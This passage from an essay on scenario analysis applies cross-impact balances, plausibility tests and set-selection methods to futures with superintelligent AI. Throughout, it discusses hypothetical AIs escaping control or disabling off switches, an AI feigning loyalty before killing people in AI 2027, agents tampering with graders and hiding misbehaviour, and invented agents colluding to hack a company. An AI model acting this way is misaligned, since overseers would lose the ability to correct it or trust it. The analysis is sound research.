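| Humans can stop it | – | – | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans cannot stop it | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Values people | +1 | −1 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Indifferent | −2 | +2 | – | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Hostile | −3 | +3 | – | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Functional only | 0 | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
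| With sentience | −1 | +1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Many | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | −1 | – | – |

Each score represents a causal claim. People who can stop an AI can also correct its aims, so the first row favours an AI that values people. An AI that nobody can stop would tend to prevent rivals. People would hesitate to switch off an AI that can suffer, and they could more easily do without one AI if they had others. Competition among many AIs favours those that devote no resources to human comfort.

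Within each row, the scores for each dimension add up to zero. Weimer-Jehle recommends this because whatever promotes one value holds back its alternatives, but the method does not require it. The table has no columns for self-awareness, on the assumption that nothing else in the example affects whether an AI can feel. The two values of self-awareness therefore always tie at zero, and either is acceptable.

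The next table adds up the scores for two configurations, with the chosen values in bold. One is the paperclip AI, a single, non-sentient AI that is indifferent to people and that humans cannot stop. The other is a single, sentient AI that values people and that humans can stop.

| Configuration | Humans can stop it | Humans cannot stop it | Values people | Indifferent | Hostile | One | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
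| Paperclip AI | −3 | **+3** | −1 | **+2** | −1 | **+3** | −3 |
| Friendly sentient AI | **−1** | +1 | **+3** | −3 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

The paperclip AI scenario is consistent because the value chosen in each dimension has the highest total. For example, "Humans cannot stop it" gets +2 from the AI's indifference, 0 from its lack of feeling and +1 from its being the only one.

The friendly sentient AI scenario is inconsistent because its assumption about power, "humans can stop it", scores −1, while the alternative scores +1. The AI's goodwill adds 1 to the assumption's score, but its sentience and the absence of a replacement each subtract 1. It is logically possible for people to have a friendly, sentient AI and keep the ability to switch it off, but according to these scores they would tend to lose that ability.

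Changing one score reverses this result. Suppose an expert thinks a friendly AI would build its own off switch and guard it against tampering, and so raises the effect of "values people" on "humans can stop it" from +1 to +3. Both values of power then total +1, which makes the configuration barely consistent. Whether it belongs in the set therefore depends on how far a well-meaning AI would go to preserve human control, which experts could usefully debate.

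With the original scores, five of the 24 configurations are consistent:

- One friendly, unfeeling AI that humans can stop.
- Many friendly, sentient AIs that humans can stop.
- One friendly, sentient AI that humans cannot stop.
- One indifferent, unfeeling AI that humans cannot stop.
- One hostile, sentient AI that humans cannot stop.

All five are among the 18 that passed the pairwise test. That test also kept the scenario of a hostile AI that humans can stop, since such an AI could hide its hostility for a while. CIB rejects this scenario because the AI would be working to escape human control.

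### Repairing an inconsistent scenario

An analyst can try to repair an inconsistent configuration by replacing each losing value with the one that has the highest total. In the case of the friendly sentient AI, people then lose the ability to stop the AI. The result is consistent and resembles Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario.

Other repairs take longer, because each change can upset something else. If many friendly, unfeeling AIs start out under human control, competition first makes them indifferent. Then they escape control and one eliminates the rest, so the repair ends with the paperclip AI. In one of Weimer-Jehle's examples with the five acquaintances, only Tom's and Nancy's opinions are inconsistent at first, but after five rounds of repair all five people have changed their minds. Some repairs repeat the same changes endlessly, and a score table may have no consistent configuration.

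These steps are mainly a way to search for consistent configurations, though they look like a history. An analyst can repair every fault at once or only the worst one. Weimer-Jehle finds that this choice does not affect which configurations are consistent, but it can affect which configuration a repair ends at and which circles appear. The order of events in a story therefore needs its own justification.

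CIB can also catch some three-way contradictions. In the shutdown example, suppose obedience and the order each add 1 to "off" and subtract 1 from "running", while disobedience and the absence of an order each subtract 2 from "off" and add 2 to "running". An obedient AI that has received the order then scores +2 for "off" and −2 for "running", so CIB rejects a story in which it keeps running. If the AI is disobedient or has received no order, "running" scores higher.

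Adding up scores fails when the effect of one value reverses depending on another. Suppose two AIs each want either to protect people or to remove them, and they fight only if their aims differ. One AI's wish to protect people then promotes war if the other wants to remove them and peace if the other also wants to protect them, so no single score is right. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, handles such cases with separate tables for different conditions. Analysts can also add dimensions, though each one gives them more scores to guess. Weimer-Jehle (2009) proved that with enough added dimensions, CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states.

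### An indifferent AI that leaves people alone

A configuration can be consistent today and still contain something that slowly destroys it. Weimer-Jehle lists the assumption of stable trends among CIB's limitations. The consistent paperclip configuration, for example, fits both a story in which the AI takes all the land next week and one in which it ignores people for centuries, because none of the four variables describes how the AI uses its power.

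The peaceful scenario holds together only if the AI's use of land and energy levels off before it cuts into what people need, or grows only by drawing on resources they don't. The same must be true of every later version of the AI and any successor it builds.

An AI with a modest goal might not stop once it has achieved it. An AI that wants to factor one very large number could stop when it finds the factors, or it could keep building computers to check its answer. If it were indifferent to humans, it would have no reason to spare a farm when using the land would make it even slightly more certain. For the AI to stop, the writer has to assume that it regards some degree of certainty as enough.

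People must also give the indifferent AI no reason to act against them. They might try to switch it off or build a rival, so either they must be too weak to threaten it or the AI must not mind the risk. A writer could avoid these assumptions by giving the AI some slight concern for people, but then it would no longer be indifferent.

### A captive that stays captive

The AI in Tegmark's enslaved god scenario would almost certainly escape eventually if its yearly chance of escape never changed. The scenario can last only if that chance falls fast enough. Suppose it is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly chances then add up to no more than 2 percent, so the AI has at least a 98 percent chance of remaining captive forever. If the chance instead falls to a half of 1 percent in the second year, a third of 1 percent in the third, a quarter of 1 percent in the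 fourth and so on, the sum grows without limit and escape is again almost certain.

A scenario of permanent captivity assumes that the AI's captors always improve faster than the AI does, and that no future government or owner ever releases it on purpose. If twenty countries each hold one AI, all twenty must succeed. If escapes are independent and each AI has the same constant yearly chance of escaping, holding twenty AIs for fifty years is as likely to succeed as holding one for a thousand.

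Alternatively, the AI may not want to leave. With the invented scores, a scenario with a single, unfeeling AI that humans can stop is consistent if the AI values people. If the AI is indifferent to them, the scenario fails by six points, because "humans can stop it" scores −3 and the alternative scores +3. But if the AI stays because of its own aims, the scenario depends on how its developers gave it those aims, and the lock is only a precaution.

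A writer can also claim only that confinement lasts for a limited time. A single captive AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape each year has about a 97 percent chance of still being confined after thirty years. A scenario that ends then, with a decision about what to do next, depends much less on luck than one in which the AI stays confined forever.

### Intuitive scenarios under formal tests

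Scenario writers who rely on intuition can miss such problems even in a well-studied field. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied CIB to the widely used emissions scenarios that the UN's climate panel published in 2000. The four main storylines varied greatly in internal consistency, and the set underrepresented futures in which development relies heavily on carbon.

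The missing future is arguably the more important finding. Because CIB can check every combination, it can find consistent scenarios that nobody thought to write, as well as remove bad ones. A planner who used only the published set would have paid too little attention to a future with very high emissions.

Weimer-Jehle's 2023 book gives a similar lesson with an imaginary city, where planners use a two-axis grid to write transport scenarios. A CIB analysis reveals a flaw in one of them, "The Unfinished", and leads to a corrected and extended grid. This teaching example shows how to carry out such a check, but because it is invented, it isn't evidence of how often intuitive scenarios fail.

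The climate result also depends on the scores. The storylines' writers might have defended a storyline judged inconsistent by disputing a few scores, but they would have had to say which ones and why. No one has to do this for a scenario built by intuition.

### Experts' judgements and surprising futures

Critics object that formal tests only return what the experts put in. Weimer-Jehle accepts this, and his book lists among CIB's limitations that it studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, describes versions of CIB that follow a scenario through time as structured expert judgement, and warns against treating their results like those of an economic model tested against data.

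A consistency check can still be useful. Someone may believe both that indifferent AIs work to escape control and that an indifferent superintelligence will remain a company's obedient tool. The check reveals the conflict whether or not either belief is true. But it doesn't provide evidence for either belief, and beliefs about superintelligence rest on far less evidence than beliefs about energy and income.

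Formal tests may also discard futures that deserve attention. With the invented scores, every configuration with many AIs that humans cannot stop is inconsistent. This excludes the world in which competing AIs gradually squeeze people out, because of two guesses, that an AI nobody can stop would prevent rivals and that an indifferent AI would too. If both effects were zero, a world of many indifferent, unfeeling AIs that humans cannot stop would be consistent. Ross reports that Salo and colleagues make a related criticism in risk analysis. They say that consistency rules can leave very few scenarios or none, and do not guarantee that risk estimates are cautious enough.

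One remedy is to also consider scenarios whose inconsistency is too small to be significant, as Weimer-Jehle does. If the example allowed failures of up to two points, two more configurations would pass: the friendly sentient AI that humans can stop, and many indifferent, unfeeling AIs that humans can stop. Analysts can also introduce a surprise event. Weimer-Jehle adds a global economic crisis to the score table for an imaginary country and checks which scenarios are then consistent.

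Ross's remedy is to treat the scores as uncertain. In a model of the shift to low-carbon energy, with fifteen factors of three values each, Ross ran 500 simulations that included random shocks and varied the scores at random around the original estimates, more widely in later periods. Emissions ended up high in 2.8 percent of these simulations, compared with zero or nearly zero percent of the runs that did not vary the scores this way. The experiment shows how a single table of best guesses can hide a bad outcome, but Ross does not present the 2.8 percent as a real-world probability. The original estimates came from panels of experts simulated by AI, a technique described in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026).

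An inconsistent state can also matter a great deal while it lasts. A world where people can still stop a hostile AI fails the test under the invented scores, because the AI would be working to escape. If escaping took two years, people would have those two years to save themselves. A team that finds such a state should keep it as a stage in a longer scenario and explain what comes next.

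## Judging how plausible a scenario is

Five of the 24 configurations in the four-variable example passed the test of mutual support, but that test only compared them with a table of invented scores. A scenario can be coherent but implausible, like the one in which a superintelligence keeps humanity as gardeners for its orchids. A government therefore needs some reason to think a scenario could happen before preparing for it.

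Showing that a scenario is plausible is easier than showing that it is probable. A fire is plausible in every house on a street, because wiring fails and people forget pans on the stove, but it is improbable in any one house this year. Someone who calls a scenario plausible claims to know a way it could come about, while calling it probable also requires comparing it with the alternatives. Several incompatible scenarios can all be highly plausible, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

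### Reasons to take a scenario seriously

Wiek and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, treat a scenario as plausible when there is enough evidence to consider that it could occur. An analyst can look for that evidence with four questions:

- Is there a known mechanism that leads from the present to the outcome?
- Has something similar happened before, or is it happening somewhere now?
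- Is there evidence for every important step, or only for the first few?
- Do informed people who disagree with the author accept that it could happen?

Precedent is the hardest of these to find for superintelligence. The usual candidate is evolution, on the argument that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce something similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, describes a problem with this argument that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on one Earth-like planet in ten or almost never, so our own existence doesn't show how easily intelligence evolves. The intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants is better evidence, because people would be here to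 ask the question even if those animals were not intelligent. But even a perfect precedent would show only that people can build a superintelligence, not how it would treat them.

Here is how the five consistent configurations might fare. The entries are rough judgements, and a reader may well dispute them.

| Scenario | How it could come about | Nearest precedent | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
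| One indifferent, unfeeling AI that humans cannot stop | Developers reward the wrong thing, and the AI needs resources to get more of it | Game-playing systems that circled forever to collect points | No system has ever gained so much power |
| One friendly, unfeeling AI that humans can stop | Developers train it to value people and correct their mistakes | Models that mostly share people's judgements about fictional dilemmas | Knowing the right answer is different from wanting to act on it |
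| Many friendly, sentient AIs that humans can stop | Several developers succeed, and their AIs turn out to feel | None for the feeling | Nobody has a convincing test for sentience |
| One friendly, sentient AI that humans cannot stop | People hesitate to switch off something that can suffer, until they no longer can | Human reluctance to kill animals that seem to suffer | It needs sentience, goodwill and great power together |
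| One hostile, sentient AI that humans cannot stop | The AI resents how people treated it | Human revenge | It needs feeling and also a very human kind of resentment |

Three of the five scenarios rely on sentience, which is a serious weakness. A writer can sometimes fix this by removing sentience from a scenario that doesn't need it. For example, if people can't switch off a friendly AI because their hospitals depend on it, the writer doesn't have to explain how it came to have feelings. The hostile AI scenario is harder to fix because the AI's hostility comes from a grudge.

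Review by critics is less useful when the critics all know one another. The Centre for Future Generations asked outside experts whether its scenarios were plausible, and hoped they would expose blind spots. Two of those experts, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about superintelligence, and the Centre used that project's estimates as an upper limit for how much computing power developers could have. Kokotajlo also gave feedback on the RAND review, as did Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society much more slowly. Any agreement among these works is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among people who had never met. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about forecasters in general, who share social networks and incentives and can therefore make the same mistakes.

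The Centre's staff concede that people judge plausibility differently. Familiarity probably explains part of this. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, suggest that planners also pay attention to how uncomfortable a scenario is and to their own ignorance. A scenario that everyone accepts at once may only reflect what they already believed.

### Why detail persuades

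A good story can make a future seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, a 31-year-old woman who was single, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

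Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, but critics dispute their interpretation. Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, in which case their answer was reasonable.

Another of the experiments is harder to explain this way, and it matters more for scenarios. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Each person saw only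 one version, so nobody could misread it by contrast with the other. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, and they apparently did not think of enough reasons on their own.

The same thing can happen with AI. Compare these two statements:

- By 2040, an AI runs some country's power grid and people cannot take it back.
- After a cyberattack blacks out three cities, a frightened government hands its power grid to an AI, and by 2040 people cannot take it back.

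The second is easier to believe, but it is only one way the first could come true. The government might instead have chosen the AI because it was cheap.

Sarma and colleagues report two opposing views of detailed scenarios. (Language models drafted most of the researchers' text under their direction, and the researchers checked and revised it.) Supporters think detail makes an abstract debate concrete, because a critic has to name the step that seems implausible. Sceptics reply that a writer can combine individually plausible steps into an implausible whole.

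Both views seem right. Details help people find mistakes. If someone proves that no government would react to a blackout by giving away its grid, the author learns that this particular route fails, but the broader claim about AI and power grids may still be true. So it makes sense to write a scenario in detail but estimate the probability of the broad outcome, since the probability of the exact story will be close to zero however good the story is.

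### Whether to attach probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. Its staff wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it, rather than ask which was most likely.

Climate scientists had argued long before about whether scenarios should have probabilities. The UN's climate panel published its emissions scenarios in 2000 without them, and the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that people who had to act on the scenarios would then guess the probabilities themselves. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurement, which isn't possible for the future choices of societies.

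Schneider's worry is easy to illustrate. Suppose a minister receives the four-variable example without probabilities and treats every configuration as equally likely. The answers then depend on which version of the set the minister happens to see:

| Set the minister sees | Share with a hostile AI | Share in which humans cannot stop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 configurations | 33% | 50% |
| The 18 that passed the pairwise test | 11% | 50% |
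| The 5 that support themselves | 20% | 60% |

These numbers come from how the team divided up the dimensions and what it removed. Nobody intended them as forecasts, but a reader with no other estimates may use them that way.

Better numbers are hard to find. Sarma and colleagues describe a method that Tom Davidson used to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. It starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In its simplest form, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. If each of the 70 years from 1956 to 2025 counts as a failed attempt, the chance for the following year is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. Davidson's versions also adjust for how fast research is growing and for what counts as an attempt, and his central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century.

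For the question of whether a superintelligence will value people, n is zero, so the rule gives one half, which is only the assumption it started from. With three dispositions, the corresponding answer is one third for each, or one quarter if someone split indifference into two kinds.

Asking experts doesn't avoid the problem. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116, though the two events sound almost the same. A question about how an AI will weigh human interests can be worded in even more ways. Discussion may not produce agreement either. In a tournament on existential risk, expert forecasters and specialists in the subject still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate.

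Precise numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that such calculations were very common. One paper proposed 5 percent as the minimum acceptable level of risk from powerful AI. They argue that figures like this make the people who use them seem objective and push readers toward action. That warning is fair, but a phrase like "a serious risk" can also push people to act, and it leaves unclear whether the writer means 1 percent or 60 percent.

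A probability is more useful if it shows what a decision would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the future would differ under different choices. For the grid AI, a team might estimate how likely people are to lose control within ten years if engineers keep a manual backup and if they don't. Two forecasters who disagree about superintelligence might still agree that the backup would halve the risk.

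A team could also limit the damage from bad numbers by giving rough ranges for a few broad outcomes, stating what those ranges depend on, and giving none for the individual stories. The ratings in Kilian and colleagues' survey would not be enough to produce these ranges, because people rated each value separately.

### When "if" turns into "when"

Bareis and colleagues have a more basic objection to scenarios about AI that escapes human control, which they borrow from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. He described a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", in which an author asks what would follow if something possible happened, then a few pages later demands action on the consequences as though the event were already on its way.

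For example, a writer might suppose that somebody builds a superintelligence that can suffer, ask whether deleting it would be murder, and conclude that parliaments should start work on the criminal law now. Each step may be reasonable, but the conclusion holds only if such an AI is likely enough to justify the work, and the writer has offered no evidence that it is.

The researchers searched two large databases of academic work in September 2024 to find out how common such reasoning was. They found 233 entries and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. At least two of the three researchers read each one. Many of the papers used consciousness, sentience or autonomy to mark the point at which people lose control of AI, and often took for granted that AI would acquire them. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, data centres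 and politics.

Their checklist for judging such futures includes these questions, slightly shortened:

- Do the authors infer general ability from games and benchmarks?
- Do they switch from AI to superintelligence without explaining how one becomes the other?
- Do they treat human-like properties as the inevitable result of more computing power?
- Do they discuss who owns the AI, what infrastructure it needs and how governments regulate it?
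- Do the authors or their employers gain something from attention to the subject?

Asking about computing power would identify many weak scenarios. Asking about motives helps in deciding how far to trust a claim that nobody can check, but it doesn't show whether the event could happen. A company might exaggerate a real danger to seem important.

Some of the criticism does not apply to the scenario sets in this field. The review covered only papers in the two databases, so it left out most work by think tanks and forecasters. Özcan and colleagues' five scenarios include plenty about investment, chips and politics, including an invasion of Taiwan. An AI also needs only functional self-awareness to resist a shutdown, so humans could lose control of an AI that has no feelings.

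The review's main example of a careful sceptic is David Thorstad, who argues that runaway improvement would meet physical limits and that chips are already improving more slowly. The other papers lacked this kind of background condition. His argument has not settled the question, because developers can also buy more chips and find better methods. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about four- to sixfold per year since 2010.

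Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", the historian David Brock's phrase for problems that it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. They want attention to shift to the harms AI already causes and the power of the companies that own it. Their review gives good reasons to reject many arguments for these scenarios, but those aren't reasons to reject the scenarios themselves, because a paper's failure to explain how something could happen doesn't show that it can't.

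### Planning for what is unlikely

Defence planners look for contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding, and prepare for them without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues note that an attack like that of 11 September 2001, or a crisis over Taiwan, deserves thorough planning even if people consider it unlikely, because the consequences would be severe. A 1 percent chance of an event that kills ten million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, which most governments would pay a great deal to prevent.

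This reply works only for scenarios that have already passed some test of plausibility. Without such a test it would work for any scenario, since a writer can always offset a smaller chance by imagining a larger disaster. Sarma and colleagues admit that the argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

They also list drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on a present one. A few large companies may be able to afford strict rules that would ruin their smaller competitors, which would concentrate power over AI. Badly designed rules could hold back defensive uses of AI. These drawbacks attract less attention than a vivid catastrophe because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make.

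The comparison with Taiwan also supports part of the Karlsruhe criticism. Officers can plan for an unlikely invasion because they know how wide the strait is, how many ships each side has and where the ships could land. People who write scenarios in which an AI takes over can't know as much, but they can at least say what hardware the AI runs on, who could disconnect it and why they don't.

### Forecasts that change what happens

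A scenario can also affect its own chances of coming true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its plans. Moore said it became more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace.

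Scenarios about AI might do the same. If a government reads that its rival will have a superintelligence by 2030 and use it to dominate the world, it may start a crash programme of its own. The rival sees the programme and speeds up. Both may then neglect safety, and an AI that nobody had time to test properly may take over, as the scenario described.

A warning can prevent the outcome it describes. Suppose engineers read a scenario in which the grid AI disables its off switch, and it persuades them to install a mechanical one. The AI never gets out of control, and ten years later someone lists the scenario as a failed prediction. Nobody can tell whether the scenario was wrong or useful without knowing what people would have done if they had never read it.

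This makes it harder to learn from experience, which is already scarce. Human-level AI, in the sense forecasters usually mean, would arrive only once, so nobody has a record of predicting it well. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

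Forecasters have a record on smaller questions. From 2021 to 2023, Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of how well AI would do on several benchmarks, including a test of competition mathematics. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and professional forecasters underestimated the progress, and the results fell at the far upper end of what they had considered possible. The professional forecasters, chosen for their accuracy on other subjects, were the furthest off. Forecasts can therefore be wrong because they are too cautious, which is a reason not to dismiss a scenario just because it seems too fast. However, none of these questions was about what an AI would do with its abilities.

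### Grading *AI 2027*

Readers can compare a scenario with actual events if it includes dates and numbers. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research, until each generation designs the next. In late 2027 the company's researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

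The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. The AI pretends to be loyal until it controls enough robots and factories to do without people, and in 2030 it kills nearly all of them. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to systems whose reasoning its researchers can read, and builds a superintelligence that does what it is told. People become rich and safe, but a handful of officials and executives have enormous power because they control the AI.

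In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. For each quantity, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, they compared its actual change with the change the scenario predicted. For example, if the scenario predicted that a score would rise by 40 points in a year and it rose by 26, progress was at 65 percent of the predicted pace. Their overall result for the quantitative predictions was also very roughly 65 percent. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions, which described what AI systems could do and how people used them, were on pace.

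At 65 percent of the pace, developments that the scenario fits into 12 months would take about 18. That is a good result for a forecast that many readers considered absurdly fast. However, two of the scenario's authors made this assessment themselves, it covers only the first and least surprising part of the story, and the average depends on which quantities they included. Benchmarks are also a problem because developers may train their systems on similar questions. Sarma and colleagues report that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. They consider this difference less important for planners than the shift toward earlier dates over the previous five years.

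The grade provides almost no information about how AI will treat people. Both endings share the same events through 2025, 2026 and most of 2027, so they predict the same benchmark scores and revenue for that period. A reader who thought the two endings equally likely in April 2025 should still think so whether progress turns out to be at 30, 65 or 100 percent of the predicted pace, because each result is just as probable under one ending as under the other.

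The pace of progress could matter indirectly, because slower progress gives researchers more time to learn an AI's goals before it becomes powerful. A direct test would have to use something that differs between the endings, such as whether researchers can still follow the reasoning of their most capable systems, or whether companies withdraw a system caught deceiving them. Even then, an AI that values people and one that is waiting for a chance to act against them might produce the same evidence for years.

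The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios have the same limitation. Its staff estimated how fast the largest training runs would grow in each one, with initial rates from 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau to 3.5-fold in Take-off. These numbers could help a reader in 2028 tell which of the five scenarios the world resembles. But they would not distinguish Take-off's two endings until 2031, which might be too late for a warning. In that year, AIs trying to consolidate their power push growth above its earlier trend in one of the endings.

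### What an incident could support

Evidence about behaviour, such as Lo and Zhao's example of agents that tried to tamper with the system grading them, is more relevant than evidence about pace. A more extreme, invented case can show how much such evidence would support. Suppose a developer tests the hacking abilities of a thousand AI agents and intends to keep them isolated from one another. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and 600 of them break into the computers of a company unconnected to the test.

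Investigators then read the messages and conclude that the agents were mainly looking for a way to get a better score, and that the company's computers were a means to it. Nothing in this would suggest that the agents wanted to hurt the company.

That would be good evidence for the step in the paperclip scenario where an AI harms outsiders while pursuing an unrelated goal. It would be weak evidence for the rest of the scenario if the agents were far from superintelligent and people could still stop them. The developer might need days to work out that its own agents were responsible, so a scenario in which humans can stop an AI should allow for the time they need to notice what it is doing.

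The incident also wouldn't show that the agents gave human interests no weight. The agents might have given them a little weight but cared more about the score, or they might not have understood that the target was real. The evidence for their motives would come from what they wrote, and developers have already seen models learn to hide misbehaviour from their written reasoning. The other 400 agents did not take part, which could mean that they objected, were busy or never saw the messages.

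For the number of AIs, the case would fall between the two values. The agents were separate enough that many stayed out, but those that joined worked together like parts of a single system. The case would be a reason to doubt that many AIs will keep one another in check, at least when they come from the same developer.

A single incident can't show how often similar ones happen, so researchers need repeated trials. For example, they might run two models 100 times each on the same tasks in a simulated environment and find that the newer model completes an attack nobody asked for in 20 runs and the older one in 5.

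A system has to be both willing and able to complete an attack, so this result alone would not show that dispositions get worse as AI becomes more capable. If the older model attempted just as many attacks and failed at most of them, its disposition could be the same as the newer one's. Counting attempts as well as successes would help to separate willingness from ability. The results would also apply only to these tasks, and either model might have suspected that it was in a simulation.

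## Selecting a set, comparing sets and using them

Each scenario in a set should add something that the others lack. If a government received four coherent, plausible scenarios that all described a single AI nobody could stop, the last three would add little to the first, and the government could still be badly prepared. There is also little room for repetition. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, note that people find it difficult to compare many different scenarios, and that analysts usually write stories for only three to five.

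### Distance between scenarios

The simplest measure of distance between two configurations is the number of dimensions on which they differ. In the four-variable example, this distance ranges from 0 to 4. The table below gives short names to the five configurations that were self-supporting under the invented scores. The weights, also invented, represent how probable a planner might consider each configuration.

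| Scenario | Can humans stop it? | Disposition | Sentient? | Number | Invented weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal tool | Yes | Values people | No | One | 30% |
| Friendly crowd | Yes | Values people | Yes | Many | 10% |
| Kind ruler | No | Values people | Yes | One | 15% |
| Paperclip AI | No | Indifferent | No | One | 40% |
| Vengeful ruler | No | Hostile | Yes | One | 5% |

The distances between them are:

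| | Friendly crowd | Kind ruler | Paperclip AI | Vengeful ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loyal tool** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Friendly crowd** | – | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Kind ruler** | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| **Paperclip AI** | – | – | – | 2 |

A planner who wants four scenarios without near-duplicates can choose the set with the largest minimum distance between any two scenarios. That minimum is 1 for any set that includes both rulers and 2 for a set that leaves out either one. The sum of the six distances breaks the tie, because it is 16 without the kind ruler and 14 without the vengeful one. The diverse set is therefore the loyal tool, the friendly crowd, the paperclip AI and the vengeful ruler.

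The four most probable scenarios have 95 percent of the weight, while the diverse set has 85 percent. The diverse set includes the vengeful ruler instead of the kind one, so the planner gives up ten percentage points to include the only scenario in which an AI wants people to suffer.

The most probable scenarios can be much more alike when there are more to choose from. Suppose that each dimension of the example has one value with a 70 percent chance, that the other two dispositions have a 15 percent chance each, and that the dimensions are independent. The most probable of the 24 configurations combines the four likeliest values and has a 24 percent chance. The next three differ from it only in power, self-awareness or number, and have a chance of about 10 percent each. All four have the same disposition, so a reader would not learn from them how the outcome depends on what the AI wants.

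Counting the dimensions on which two scenarios differ is a crude measure of how different they are. The two rulers are the closest pair in the table, but life under one would be very different from life under the other. A planner could count disposition twice to reflect this. The smallest distance in every possible set of four would then be 2, and the same four scenarios would still have the largest sum. A team can also count something twice by accident, for example by adding a dimension that mostly rises and falls with power.

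### Choosing from thousands of configurations

There are about 41 billion ways to choose four scenarios from a thousand, so researchers have turned the choice into an optimisation problem for a computer. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) presents a method for finding the most diverse small set in a morphological field. Its measure of diversity is designed to work even when people are unsure how to frame the dimensions or what should count as diverse. CGIAR, an international network for agricultural research, and its partners used the method's software to write regional scenarios about food security and environmental change.

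Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that a set with the greatest distances may omit some values. This could easily happen in the example, where the set without the vengeful ruler has no hostile AI but has the same smallest distance as the diverse set. Their method finds the smallest set of configurations that together include every value. If several sets are equally small, it picks the one whose least consistent member is most consistent. They used the method to find scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization.

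The friendly crowd, the paperclip AI and the vengeful ruler are enough to cover every value in the example. The loyal tool adds no new value, but it adds a new combination of values. Without it, every AI that people can stop can also suffer, and a reader might conclude that human control always raises a moral problem.

Scenarios in a diverse set can still differ in ways that don't matter to the decision. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) look for diversity and also for scenarios that expose weaknesses in a proposed policy. They applied this approach to plans for climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins. By the same reasoning, a ministry that plans to rely on an off switch needs a scenario in which the switch fails, even if that scenario closely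 resembles another in the set.

Other researchers have measured the diversity of sets already in use. Carlsen's *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* found that a set of climate storylines could have been more diverse. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) examined six major sets in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* and found that they were relatively diverse. They also noticed a trade-off between covering more possibilities and avoiding redundant scenarios. Returning the kind ruler to the example set would fill a gap, since no other scenario has a friendly AI that people cannot stop. But the set would then contain two scenarios that differ on only one dimension.

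### Polyscene

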